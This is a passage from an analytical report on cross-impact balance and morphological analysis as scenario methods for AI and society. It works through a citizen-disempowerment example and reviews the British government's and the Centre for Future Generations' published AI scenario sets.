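The scores are invented for illustration, but each has a reason. Highly capable AI replaces paid work. Governments tax whatever people and companies earn. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI firms needs its citizens' cooperation less than one funded mainly by taxes on wages, so it can ignore them somewhat more. Citizens with political influence can vote for laws that protect their jobs.

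Nothing in the box influences AI capability, so both of its states score 0 and either can be part of a consistent scenario. If capability is moderate, income from work scores at least 2 − 1 = +1 whatever citizens' influence is, so it outscores income from AI-run capital. Income from work then supports revenue from wages, which supports strong influence. If capability is high, income from work scores at most −2 + 1 = −1, so income from AI-run capital outscores it. Revenue then comes from AI firms, and citizens' influence is weak. Two of the 16 scenarios are therefore consistent, one for each level of capability.

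Suppose a member of the team thinks that voters would defend human work much more strongly, for example by reserving many jobs for people. The team raises its judgement of how strong political influence affects income from work from +1 to +3 and leaves every other judgement unchanged. Both original scenarios stay consistent, and a third also becomes consistent, in which AI is highly capable but people still live by their work, wages fund the state and citizens are influential.

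| Scenario | Work / AI-run capital | Wages / AI firms | Strong / weak influence | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate capability, work, wages, strong | +3 / −3 | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | yes |
| High capability, AI-run capital, AI firms, weak | −3 / +3 | −2 / +2 | −1 / +1 | yes |
| High capability, work, wages, strong (original score, +1) | −1 / +1 | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | no |
| High capability, work, wages, strong (raised score, +3) | +1 / −1 | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | yes |

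The higher score changes only the total for income from work. High capability contributes −2, so raising the contribution of strong influence from +1 to +3 moves the total from −1 to +1. Even +2 would have been enough, because a tie counts as consistent. So the team only needs to agree on whether organised citizens could protect human work at least as strongly as capable AI erodes it, not on the exact score. If they could, a country with highly capable AI has two consistent scenarios, and the consistency rule does not determine which one it would end up in.

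The dispute that the morphological box left open depends on a different cell. In the contested scenario, AI is highly capable, AI-run capital provides most income, AI firms fund the state, and citizens keep strong influence. The original scores make this scenario inconsistent, because revenue from AI firms pushes influence from strong to weak. Someone who trusts elections and courts might change the cell from −1 to 0, meaning that the source of revenue makes no difference. Strong and weak influence would then tie, and the contested scenario would be consistent, as would the two original ones. At +1, the contested scenario would replace the one in which influence is weak. The two sides can therefore say exactly what they disagree about, but the matrix doesn't help them find out who is right.

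CIB also allows other influences to outweigh an incompatibility between two states, whereas morphological analysis rules the pair out entirely. The team had ruled out AI-run capital together with revenue from wages. In the matrix, the same pair fails because AI-run capital has a score of −2 for wages and nothing else affects revenue. If another driver pushed revenue towards wages with a score of +3, the pair could appear in a consistent scenario. This is useful when "incompatible" means "unlikely". If two states can't coexist, the team can enter a very large negative score, since the arithmetic does not require scores to stay between −3 and +3.

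Causal direction roughly doubles the work. If S is the total number of states and driver i has sᵢ of them, the number of judgements is

S² − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The example needs 8² − 4 × 2² = 48 judgments, compared with 24 for morphological analysis. The 14-driver box by Kilian and colleagues would need 1,962. Some of these take little thought, because a team can fill a whole block with zeros when one driver has no direct effect on another. In the four-driver matrix, 32 of the 48 cells are zero.

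### How firmly a scenario holds

The consistency value of a driver is the impact score of its chosen state minus the highest score among its other states. A scenario's consistency value is the lowest of these, because a single driver with a negative value makes the whole scenario inconsistent. The size of a negative value measures how far the scenario is from being consistent.

In the four-driver example, nothing influences capability, so its value is always 0, which makes the value of every consistent scenario 0 too. Leaving capability out is more informative. With the original scores, the moderate-capability scenario has margins of 6 for income, 4 for revenue and 4 for influence. The high-capability scenario has margins of 6, 4 and 2, so its weakest point is the claim that citizens lose influence.

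When a driver has two states with opposite scores, changing a single judgement by one point is enough to close a margin of 2, because raising one score by a point lowers the other by a point. Three of the 14 inconsistent scenarios also fail by only 2. Two are the scenarios just discussed, in which AI is highly capable and citizens stay influential. The third combines moderate capability with AI-run capital, AI firms and weak citizen influence.

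A team that tolerated a gap of 2 would keep five scenarios instead of two. Weimer-Jehle's textbook allows this kind of tolerance and sets the threshold for significant inconsistency based on the number of drivers. Reporting only the two fully consistent scenarios here would imply false precision, since few experts could defend the difference between a score of −1 and 0.

The total impact score is the sum of the impact scores of all the chosen states, so it shows how much support a scenario's states give one another overall. It is 0 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 for the moderate-capability scenario and 0 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for the high-capability one. A high total does not make a scenario consistent. In the example of the five acquaintances, the inconsistent scenario in which Tom and Nancy hold the wrong opinions has a total of 8, because strong support for Ray's opinion offsets the failures elsewhere in the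 sum. The consistent scenario in which everyone is indifferent has a total of only 2. The total is also not a probability, so a scenario with a total of 7 is not 7/6 as likely as one with a total of 6.

### Which changes to the scores matter

In both examples, the scores for one state's influence on all the states of another driver add up to zero. CIB doesn't require this, but Weimer-Jehle recommends it because the states of a driver exclude one another, so anything that makes income from work more likely must make some alternative less likely. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025), which applies CIB to interacting global crises, follows this convention.

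The synopsis also explains what a zero in a single cell can mean. One state may have little or no effect on another, its helpful and harmful effects may roughly cancel, or the team may be too unsure to judge. The calculation treats all three alike, so a team should ideally record which one it meant. This matters for a subject such as AI, where uncertainty about an effect calls for a very different response from a judgment that there is none.

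Weimer-Jehle proves that four kinds of change to a matrix do not affect which scenarios are consistent, so experts whose judgments differ only in these ways will get the same consistent scenarios.

Adding the same number to all the scores for one state's effect on one driver does not change which of that driver's states has the highest total. If an expert scores the effect of income from work as +4 on revenue from wages and 0 on revenue from AI firms, the team can subtract 2 from each and get +2 and −2. The gap is still 4. The team can therefore convert any matrix to zero-sum form without changing its results.

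Multiplying every influence on one driver by the same positive number also doesn't change which of its states scores highest. If a political scientist scores all the influences on the driver "citizens' influence" and boldly doubles each score, the totals for strong and weak influence both double, so the higher one stays higher. The whole matrix can be multiplied in the same way, so a scale from −3 to +3 is no better than one from −30 to +30.

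Exaggerating all the influences on a driver does not change the result, but exaggerating all the influences from a driver can. In the four-driver matrix, doubling the scores for political influence's effect on income from work would turn +1 into +2, enough to make the third scenario consistent. It is therefore safer to have one expert score all the influences on a driver than to split them between people who may use the scale differently.

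The remaining rule allows part of a score to move from one source to another. Suppose the team adds 1 to both scores for AI capability's effect on income from work, and subtracts 1 from both scores for political influence's effect on it. Moderate and high capability now score +3 and −1 instead of +2 and −2, while strong and weak influence score 0 and −2 instead of +1 and −1. Every total for income from work is the same as before, so the results don't change. Strong influence appears to promote work in the first matrix and to have no effect in the second, but the results depend on the gap between strong and weak influence, which is 2 in both. Two experts with different numbers in a cell may therefore agree completely, so a team should compare whole columns before it treats a difference as a dispute.

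Consistency values and total impact scores lack some of this protection. Doubling every entry in the matrix doubles both, so comparisons between studies that used different scales are meaningless.

### When influences don't add up

CIB assumes that influences add. High capability takes 2 points from income from work whether or not citizens are influential, and citizens' influence adds its own points. The sums can still capture some effects that involve three drivers at once.

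CIB can detect the contradiction that pair judgements missed, in which a government pays its citizens a large income while taxing both AI firms and wages lightly. Suppose a high tax of either kind scores +2 for a large income and a low tax scores −1, with the opposite scores for a small income. If only one tax is high, the large income beats the small one by +1 to −1, but if both are low, it loses by −2 to +2. Because CIB adds the scores, two low taxes can together rule out a large income even if neither does so on its own.

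No such scores can represent some other combinations. Suppose peace between two rival countries is stable when both have advanced AI or neither does, but unstable when only one has it. Let a₁ be the first country's push towards instability if it has advanced AI and a₀ its push if it doesn't, and let b₁ and b₀ be the same for the second country. For peace to be unstable when only one has it, a₁ + b₀ and a₀ + b₁ must both be positive. For peace to be stable otherwise, a₁ + b₁ and a₀ + b₀ must both be negative. But each pair of sums adds up to a₁ + a₀ + b₁ + b₀, which would have to be both positive and negative, so no scores will work.

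This seems to conflict with Weimer-Jehle's universality theorem, according to which every system with a finite number of states has at least one CIB matrix that gives exactly the right consistent scenarios. The proof starts from small matrices that reproduce the logical operations NOT and AND. For AND, a third driver should be "true" only if the first two are. Each of the first two contributes +1 to the third driver's score for "true" if it is true and −2 if it is false, so a single false input outweighs a true one. Any rule linking a finite number of states can be built from such operations, so some CIB matrix can represent it.

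The theorem guarantees that a suitable matrix exists, but Weimer-Jehle notes that complicated relationships may require adding auxiliary drivers and states to the team's original set. For the two rivals, it is enough to add one driver for which country is ahead in AI, with the states "first", "second" and "neither".

| Influence of | on first ahead | on second ahead | on neither ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
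| First country has advanced AI | +2 | −3 | +1 |
| First country lacks it | −3 | +2 | +1 |
| Second country has advanced AI | −3 | +2 | +1 |
| Second country lacks it | +2 | −3 | +1 |

If only the first country has advanced AI, "first" scores 4, "second" −6 and "neither" 2, so the first country is ahead. If both have it, "first" and "second" score −1 each and "neither" scores 2, so neither is ahead. The new driver can then influence peace directly: "neither" promotes stability, and the other two states hinder it. Adding this driver raises the number of judgements from 24 to 60 and the number of scenarios from 8 to 24.

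Noticing that a repair is needed is harder than making it. A team that scores only the original drivers will get consistent scenarios from the wrong matrix, and nothing in the output will show the mistake. The textbook lists context-dependent influences among the limitations of CIB and describes another remedy, using separate matrices for different contexts. For example, a team could score one matrix for a world in which the second country has advanced AI and another for a world in which it doesn't. Experts should therefore ask whether each important score would change if some third driver were in a different state. Gordon worried about the same gap in the older method, and universality does not close it unless the team asks this question.

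### Too few consistent scenarios

Salo and colleagues object to the consistency rule, arguing that it can leave too few scenarios to represent the range of possible futures. In one of Weimer-Jehle's own examples, about the price of oil, only 3 of 324 scenarios are consistent. Salo and colleagues also construct small matrices with no consistent scenario, including one in which the states run from low to high and the scores rise or fall steadily along that scale.

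A matrix with no consistent scenario may still describe something real. For example, strict oversight of AI could make accidents rare, which leads governments to relax oversight, which makes accidents common, which brings strict oversight back. In each of the four combinations of oversight and accident rate, one factor pushes the other to change, so none is consistent. The system cycles through them instead, and Weimer-Jehle shows that every CIB matrix has at least one consistent scenario or cycle. A matrix can also have no consistent scenario because the experts filled it in badly, and a team has to look at the scores to tell which is the case.

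The more serious criticism is that dropping inconsistent scenarios could mean dropping dangerous ones. Salo and colleagues work on problems such as the safety of nuclear waste repositories, where a regulator wants a risk estimate that is not too low. They propose going back to probabilities but using them more carefully. Experts say how many times more likely one outcome becomes if another occurs, and may give a range instead of a single figure. A computer then finds the highest and lowest overall risk compatible with all the experts' statements, without discarding any scenario in advance.

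For a regulator who needs a risk figure, that method is better than CIB. It is harder to use for AI and society, because someone would have to estimate how bad each scenario would be as well as how likely the outcomes are. The warning about discarded scenarios still applies. The scenario in which AI firms fund the state and citizens keep strong influence is inconsistent under the original scores. But a country could spend years in that position before its citizens lost their influence, and those years might be its best chance to change course.

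## Can these methods describe slow change?

A morphological box does not represent time. The scenarios that pass the pair judgements are separate situations, and the box does not connect them, which is why Duczynski's group had to arrange its sticky notes into a tree by hand. Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) goes a little further, but its consistent scenarios are situations that would last if a society reached them, while gradual disempowerment is mostly a claim about how a society gets there.

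CIB has a procedure for moving between scenarios, called succession. The analyst starts from any scenario, switches each driver that has a better-supported state to that state, and recalculates the scores. These steps are repeated until the scenario stops changing or the same few scenarios keep recurring. Weimer-Jehle presents succession as a way to search for consistent scenarios, but it also produces a sequence that readers may be tempted to treat as events unfolding over time.

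### Three steps to a loss of influence

This example uses the four-driver matrix with its original scores and starts in a country where AI has just become highly capable. People still earn their living from work, taxes on wages fund the state, and citizens have strong political influence. Nothing in the matrix affects AI capability, so it stays high throughout.

| Step | Main income | Main state revenue | Citizens' influence | Driver that moves next (score of its state / of the alternative) |
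|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | work | wages | strong | income (−1 / +1) |
| 1 | AI-run capital | wages | strong | revenue (−2 / +2) |
| 2 | AI-run capital | AI firms | strong | influence (−1 / +1) |
| 3 | AI-run capital | AI firms | weak | none |

In the run, income changes first, then revenue, then influence. This sequence resembles the gradual disempowerment hypothesis but is not evidence for it, because the run only shows what the scores imply, and the scores came from the same reasoning as the hypothesis.

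The standard CIB output would list only the last row, although a government could still act in the two middle rows, for example by protecting elections before its revenue stops depending on voters. The morphological box had even ruled out step 1, which is right if the box describes only lasting situations, but that combination could exist for a few years while legislators update tax law.

The early steps can also suggest the wrong outcome. Weimer-Jehle runs succession on the five acquaintances, starting from the inconsistent scenario discussed earlier, in which they are divided. After two steps all five agree with the statement, which suggests a consensus, but after five steps the group settles with only Nancy and Max agreeing.

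The steps have an order but no dates. One step could be a budget year or a generation, and two steps need not take equally long. The states are also coarse. Citizens' influence goes from strong to weak in one move, so a twenty-year decline would not show until the step in which the label changed. A team could use five levels each for income, revenue and influence, but the matrix would then need 210 judgements instead of 48.

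### Four ways to take a step

Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for deciding which drivers move:

- Global succession, the usual choice, moves every inconsistent driver at once to its best-supported state.
- Incremental succession also moves them all, but only to a neighbouring state, so a driver can't jump from low to high.
- Local succession moves only the most inconsistent driver, on the idea that the strongest pressure gets the fastest response.
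- Adiabatic succession uses a list of drivers ranked from fastest to slowest and moves only the first inconsistent one on it.

All four rules lead to the same consistent scenarios, because no driver moves once a scenario is consistent. The rules also produce the same path in the run above, because only one driver was inconsistent at each step, but the paths can differ in other runs.

If the effect of strong influence on income from work goes back up to +3, then with high capability, income follows citizens' influence, revenue follows income, and influence follows revenue. Two of the eight high-capability scenarios are resting points. In one, income comes from work, revenue comes from wages, and citizens' influence is strong. In the other, income comes from AI-run capital, revenue comes from AI firms, and citizens' influence is weak.

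The other six scenarios are mixed, and under global succession they never settle. Suppose AI-run capital is the main source of income, wages fund the state and citizens are influential. The next step makes work the main source of income again but shifts state revenue to AI firms. The second step shifts revenue back to wages but makes citizens weak. The third restores citizens' influence and makes AI-run capital the main source of income, which is the starting scenario. The remaining three scenarios form a similar cycle. No real country would behave like this. The cycles arise because all the drivers update at once, each responding to its neighbour's previous state.

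Moving one driver at a time removes both cycles, but the outcome depends on which driver moves first. In the same mixed scenario, if income responds fastest, influential citizens restore paid work and the country returns to the resting point with strong influence. If income is the slowest driver, revenue moves to AI firms, and citizens lose their influence and can no longer restore paid work. Under adiabatic succession, the slowest driver in this ring always decides the outcome, because the other two adjust to it before it can move.

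The most useful thing the example shows about gradual disempowerment may be that the outcome can depend on how fast each influence acts, which the matrix doesn't include. Two people could agree on every score and still disagree about the outcome because one thinks voters can change the economy faster than the economy changes the tax base.

### Why weight is not probability

An attractor is a consistent scenario or cycle in which succession ends. Its weight is the number of starting scenarios that lead to it, including its own members. These are the weights for the eight high-capability scenarios with the raised score:

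| Update rule | Work, wages, strong | AI-run capital, AI firms, weak | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 1 | 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Adiabatic, any ranking | 4 | 4 | none |
| Local, tied drivers moving together | 2 | 6 | none |

Incremental succession gives the same result as global succession here, because a driver with two states has only one neighbouring state to move to. Depending on the succession rule, an eighth, a half or a quarter of the starting scenarios lead to the first resting point, even though the matrix is the same. This share, the resting point's weight, can't be read as a probability, because the chance that citizens keep their influence would then depend on a software setting.

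Weight also depends on how finely a team divides its drivers. With the original scores, moderate and high capability each have one consistent scenario with a weight of 8. If the team splits "high" into "high" and "very high" and gives both the same scores, 16 of the 24 starting scenarios end with weak citizens, up from 8 of 16, even though nothing about the world has changed. The count also assumes that every starting combination is equally likely, whereas a real country starts from its current situation.

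Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, found the same sensitivity in a matrix based on expert judgements. The matrix has three drivers (population, income and education), each low, medium or high, which gives 27 scenarios. Under global succession, 15 scenarios lead to low population with high income and education, eight lead to a cycle, three lead to high population with medium income and education, and one, a poverty trap of high population with low income and education, leads only to itself. Under adiabatic succession the cycle disappears, and 17 scenarios lead to low population with high income and education, four to high population with medium income and education, and six to the poverty trap.

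Schweizer and colleagues conclude that the cycle is probably an artefact of changing every driver at once. The prosperous scenario had the largest weight under both rules, so weights can still be a rough guide to which attractors deserve attention, though they don't show how much to worry about an attractor with a small weight.

Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Polycrisis Core Model*, describe consistent scenarios as the world's "most probable futures" and report that over three million of about four million starting scenarios lead to one cluster of bleak ones. They calculated these weights with global succession, and their synopsis gives no weights for the other rules. The figure is a share of starting scenarios, though a reader could easily mistake it for a 75% chance of decline.

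Replacing the fixed rule with probabilistic ones does not solve this. Schweizer and colleagues also tried rules that make a driver more likely to change state the more inconsistent it is. Under these rules, the middle scenario, with high population and medium income and education, proved only weakly stable, which the ordinary consistency test does not show. Its population driver is tied between states, and under one rule the scenario had only a one in three chance of lasting another step.

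But to use such rules, someone must choose a formula for turning scores into probabilities and a setting for how closely the steps follow the scores. With the same setting, one formula put nearly all the long-run probability on a single scenario, while another spread it so widely that uncertainty was about three quarters of its maximum. Schweizer and colleagues warn against quoting a probability for any scenario on this basis.

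### Speed and effort

*Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld, 2026) goes further and argues that even the order of the steps is an artefact, because succession gives every driver a period of the same length. That seems too strong for the first run above, where the order comes from the scores, which give revenue no cause to change until income does. The argument is correct for the case with the raised score.

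They also point out that model time doesn't correspond to calendar time in any form of CIB. A team could ask its experts to estimate one duration, such as how long the fastest driver would take to respond to a shock, and scale the others to match, but the resulting dates would still be expert opinion.

Their own method does not use succession. It treats the scores around one consistent scenario as a network of pushes and calculates the steady outside push needed to move the drivers to another consistent scenario, which they call the perturbation budget. In an energy matrix with 15 drivers, the budget was 4.22 for falling back from a net-zero scenario to an intermediate one and 4.82 for the opposite move. A similar calculation for AI could suggest whether citizens would find it harder to regain influence than to lose it. A list of consistent scenarios and their weights cannot show this.

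However, the numbers are less reliable over longer distances. Between one of the fossil-fuel scenarios and net zero, the direct budgets made the move towards net zero look slightly easier, but going through an intermediate scenario made it look harder. The method also gives every driver the same basic tendency to return to its starting state, so by default it treats a constitution as changing as fast as a fuel price. It therefore improves on succession more as a measure of effort than of time.

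### A matrix for each period

Influences can change over decades, but a single matrix holds them constant. *How to deal with non-linear pathways towards energy futures* (Vögele, Poganietz and Mayer, 2019) extends CIB to non-linear trends. In this approach, known as dynamic CIB, some drivers have thresholds. If a driver reaches its threshold by the end of a period, the team builds a new matrix for the next period, and the successive scenarios form a tree. The team can't know in advance which thresholds the scenarios will reach, so it may have to call its experts back several times.

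*An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (Zhao, 2023) proposes a shortcut that divides the future into timespans. Analysts keep the same drivers and states throughout, but score a separate matrix for each timespan at the outset. They then link the highest-weight consistent scenario from each matrix into a chain.

This lets a team record that an influence will strengthen or fade. For example, citizens might protect paid work effectively in the 2030s but hardly at all in the 2050s. But the team must then make many judgements about distant conditions. A matrix with 15 drivers of three states each needs 1,890 scores, so six timespans would need 11,340. The team must also choose an update rule, because the weights depend on it. Zhao suggests matching the rule to the style of policy, using global succession to represent radical reform and local succession to represent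 fixing one problem at a time.

Zhao describes the chain as the most probable path, which repeats the mistake of treating weight as probability. The chain also carries nothing over from one timespan to the next. Zhao notes that if two opposite scenarios have equal weight, the chain may jump from one extreme to the other between neighbouring periods. The original four-driver matrix has such a tie, with both scenarios weighted 8, so a chain built from it could go from moderate capability and influential citizens to high capability and weak citizens, and back again.

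Zhao's remedy is to multiply the weights by values that the team assigns to better or worse states, or let experts vote. Either would produce a smoother story, but the story would depend partly on what the team hopes or fears. The proposal has no case study, so it is hard to say how often the problem would arise in practice.

### Shocks along the way

A pandemic, a war or a sudden advance in AI might push a society off its path for a few years. Whether it returns afterwards depends on the matrix. With the original four-driver scores and high capability, there is only one resting point, so the society returns to it after every temporary shock.

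With the raised score, there are two resting points. Suppose a country is at the one where citizens have strong influence, and an emergency government suspends elections, which temporarily weakens that influence. If influence recovers before income responds, the country returns to its original resting point. But if influence is the slowest driver to change, income moves to AI-run capital, revenue follows, and the loss of influence becomes permanent even though the emergency has ended.

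Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, provides tools for studying such cases in larger matrices. The illustration uses the 15-driver energy matrix, which came from a panel of AI-simulated experts in Ross and Ross's *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026). Each pathway has six periods, from 2025 to 2050, and begins with every driver in its middle state. Within a period the software moves one driver at a time and stops after at most seven moves, even if the scenario is still inconsistent. Ross ran 500 pathways for each type of disturbance, with three variants of one type:

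| Type of run | What varies | Pathways ending in high emissions |
|---|---|---|
| One-off shock | random changes to the scores, 4.5 times as strong in 2030 | at or near zero |
| Different "worlds" | three versions of the matrix, each with its own shock strength | at or near zero |
| Uncertain matrix | scores redrawn every period, plus shocks | 2.8% |
| Background shocks | random disturbances to the scores and their totals | at or near zero |

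In the one-off shock runs, 43% of periods ended in an inconsistent scenario, which standard CIB would discard but the software keeps. This fits the idea that societies spend much of their time between stable states. However, the figure depends heavily on the limit of seven moves, which Ross imposed because the matrix has one dominant attractor where most periods would otherwise end.

The same attractor probably helps explain why the paper, despite its title, reports no case of a temporary shock causing a lasting change of scenario. Ross and colleagues found five consistent scenarios in which the matrix can settle, but the dominant one attracts a large share of starting scenarios and kept pulling the disturbed pathways towards net zero. A team looking for lasting changes would need a matrix with at least two strong attractors, and an undisturbed pathway to compare with each shocked one.

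The 14 pathways out of 500 (2.8%) show that an uncertain matrix can uncover endings that a single best-guess matrix misses. But the spread of the redrawn scores grows each period, and by 2050 it is six times what the experts' stated confidence implies, within the limits of −3 and +3. By then many scores bear little relation to the original judgements. Ross describes many of the settings as illustrative and did not carry out a full sensitivity analysis, so the 2.8% is a reason to examine those 14 pathways, not an estimate of risk.

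These runs need experts to supply several inputs that ordinary CIB does not: a confidence level for every score, the size and timing of the shocks, and the number of moves allowed in each period. Ross calls dynamic CIB "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and warns against using it as a validated model of how societies adjust.

### When the rules themselves change

Succession changes the states of a society's drivers, but not the scores for how those drivers influence each other. In the four-driver matrix, revenue from AI firms weakens citizens by only 1 point, partly because a government still needs people as soldiers, police officers and clerks. If AI took over those jobs too, the score might fall from −1 to −3, but succession would keep using −1.

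The extensions allow scores to change, but someone has to decide how they change before the method can calculate the consequences. Vögele and colleagues use thresholds, and Zhao uses a new matrix for each timespan. Ross's software can switch between matrices during a run, though the published runs keep one matrix family throughout. Ross made the "stress" version by multiplying selected scores so that a worse attractor could dominate.

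A team that foresees a break can sometimes turn it into an ordinary driver. For example, adding the driver "who staffs the state", with "people" and "AI" as its possible values, would let the matrix represent the loss of government jobs to AI. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, at the University of Stuttgart, lists a project on multi-stage scenarios with path changes and disruptions, so better tools may be coming, but the scenarios will still leave out any break that nobody has thought of.

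Succession also computes each step from the current scenario alone, so a country that lost free elections last year has the same path back to them as one that lost them forty years ago. Schweizer and colleagues caution that the procedure makes sense only for drivers that can reverse, such as economic growth or the party in power, and not for a technological breakthrough. Political influence may be reversible at first but much less so once the people who knew how to run the old institutions have retired.

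## How have they been used for AI futures?

Morphological analysis was used in AI policy well before CIB was. Three studies have used it to build sets of AI futures: one by the British government, one by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), and one by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey of America's National Intelligence University. Each starts with every combination of its drivers' states and narrows them to between four and ten scenarios. None calculates how one scenario might turn into another, as succession does in CIB, so writers decided any year-to-year changes in the storylines.

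After the screening, people made many of the choices on grounds other than consistency. Readers see only the final few scenarios and could easily assume that the method selected them.

### Thirty-two combinations and a vote

The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) prepared its scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) uses five drivers: how capable AI becomes, how accessible it is, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Each driver has two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 2⁵ = 32 scenarios.

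It then tested each outcome against every other and dropped the combinations it found implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of the set, gives these totals but not the pairs that the team ruled out. There may have been very few. Five drivers with two states each have 40 pairs of states, and four exclusions can be enough to leave exactly 13 scenarios. (One way is to put the drivers in a row and forbid any two neighbours from both being high.)

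GO-Science scored the five winners from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each driver:

| 2023 scenario | Cooperation | Capability | Safety | Access | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

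No scenario scores above 3 for cooperation, although half of the original 32 had the cooperative extreme. GO-Science says it deliberately left out largely benign scenarios. Officials need difficult futures to test policies against, and most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action, which the scenarios leave out by design. This rule is sensible for a stress test but has nothing to do with consistency. A cooperative world also isn't necessarily benign, since countries could all agree on a safety standard that turns out not to work.

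GO-Science found that stronger international collaboration would probably help, because the problems in its scenarios are harder to manage when countries act separately. But none of the scenarios shows countries acting closely together, so officials cannot use them to check how much cooperation would help or how it might fail.

The public consultation had a similar problem. A research company discussed the five scenarios with members of the public, who found the risks of AI easier to imagine than the opportunities. That may be how most people think about AI, but it may also be because GO-Science had picked the scenarios to be difficult.

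### An update without a new count

The June 2026 update has six drivers. Reviewers had objected that "use" mixed up how widely people adopt AI with what it does to their jobs, so GO-Science made labour displacement a separate driver. Combining the two extremes of each driver would give 64 scenarios, and combining all five points on the new scales would give 15,625.

GO-Science says it used the same methodology as in 2023, but it reports no new enumeration, shortlist or vote for the new scenarios. The team reviewed the drivers, rewrote the evidence behind them and used the scales as a framework for five rewritten scenarios. Experts then examined the scenarios in workshops and peer review. The update therefore keeps the structure of a morphological box, apparently without a new screening.

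| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Cooperation now reaches 5 in Augmented Growth, although the written description of the chart puts it nearer 4. Even at the top of the scale, countries still compete and militarise AI, but they agree on shared standards. In the storyline, compliance is patchy and suspicion grows that some countries are cheating, so a cooperative future could be difficult enough for a stress test after all. GO-Science added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, which is again an editorial reason.

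Other combinations from the 2023 set are missing from the 2026 set. One 2023 scenario had very capable AI that was little used, and another had very capable AI that was fairly safe. In the 2026 set, every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption, and the only one that scores 5 for capability has the lowest possible score for security.

GO-Science acknowledges the assumption behind the first of these gaps. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, because reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. It adds that highly capable AI could still see limited adoption if access is restricted or if laws, organisations and culture hinder its use, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. A new morphological box would have included this combination of high capability and low adoption automatically, and someone would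 have had to give a reason for removing it.

The update also has what GO-Science calls a techno-political framing. No driver explicitly covers social effects such as loneliness or inequality, though the storylines discuss some of them under adoption and labour displacement. GO-Science says public trust could be among the most important influences on adoption, especially if it leads governments to intervene, but the scenarios exclude British government intervention.

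This matters for scenarios in which people slowly lose influence. In Transformation Economy, income tax revenue falls, welfare spending rises, and people overrule AI less and less. These changes resemble the drivers in the four-driver box from earlier sections, but here they are details of one storyline, so a reader can't compare it with a version in which tax revenue falls but people stay in charge.

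Users can also select from a scenario set after it is published. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set to test its own policies. It assumed advanced AI and kept three scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. All three score 4 or 5 for adoption in GO-Science's original versions. The department would probably want to consider a future in which very capable AI is available but the health service struggles to use it. It may have done so when it reinterpreted adoption for health and care.

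### Four exclusions and 210 scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) scenarios have five main storylines, each with two endings. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the product of expert consultation and morphological analysis. CFG chose morphological analysis partly because Norway had used it for security planning, and saw the British scenarios as further support for that choice. It has published its exclusions in enough detail for anyone to redo the arithmetic.

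The team began with 25 candidate drivers (its published lists name 22) and kept nine, each a yes-or-no question:

- Can AI agents reliably do routine office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times as fast?
- Do guardrails prevent large-scale misuse?
- Is there a method for aligning AI that is too advanced for people to supervise?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
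- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all others?
- Are the weights of a very large model public, so that anyone can run it?
- Are the American and Chinese governments in an AI arms race?
- Have at least 20 countries signed a binding agreement that restricts AI development?

Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 scenarios. CFG looked at pairs and triples of answers and published four exclusions:

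| Excluded combination, as coded | CFG's reason | Scenarios containing it |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research, alignment unsolved | misalignment matters less | 128 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow American lead, no agreement | these can't all be true | 64 |
| Powerful open-weight models, guardrails insufficient | a focus on misuse | 128 |
| Arms race, no automated AI research | unrealistic | 128 |

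The three exclusions leave 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 scenarios. Under the first, the alignment and arms race drivers can combine in four ways if AI automates research but only one way if it doesn't, which makes five. The second leaves seven of the eight combinations of its three drivers, and the third leaves three of four. The driver for AI agents appears in no exclusion, so both its states remain.

Only the second and fourth exclusions are judgements about what could happen. On their own, they would leave 336 scenarios. The other two remove a further 126 only because CFG considered them less relevant to policy. These make up about 42% of the 302 excluded scenarios.

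CFG acknowledges that powerful open models might spread without large-scale misuse. It left that future out because misuse matters more for policy, and because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. But that future is important for an official deciding whether to restrict open models, because in it a restriction would give up their benefits and prevent little harm.

One published ending, "A bright winter" in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, comes close to it. Open models spread widely without disaster, but they are older or smaller models, and AI progress has stalled.

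### Where the words and the code disagree

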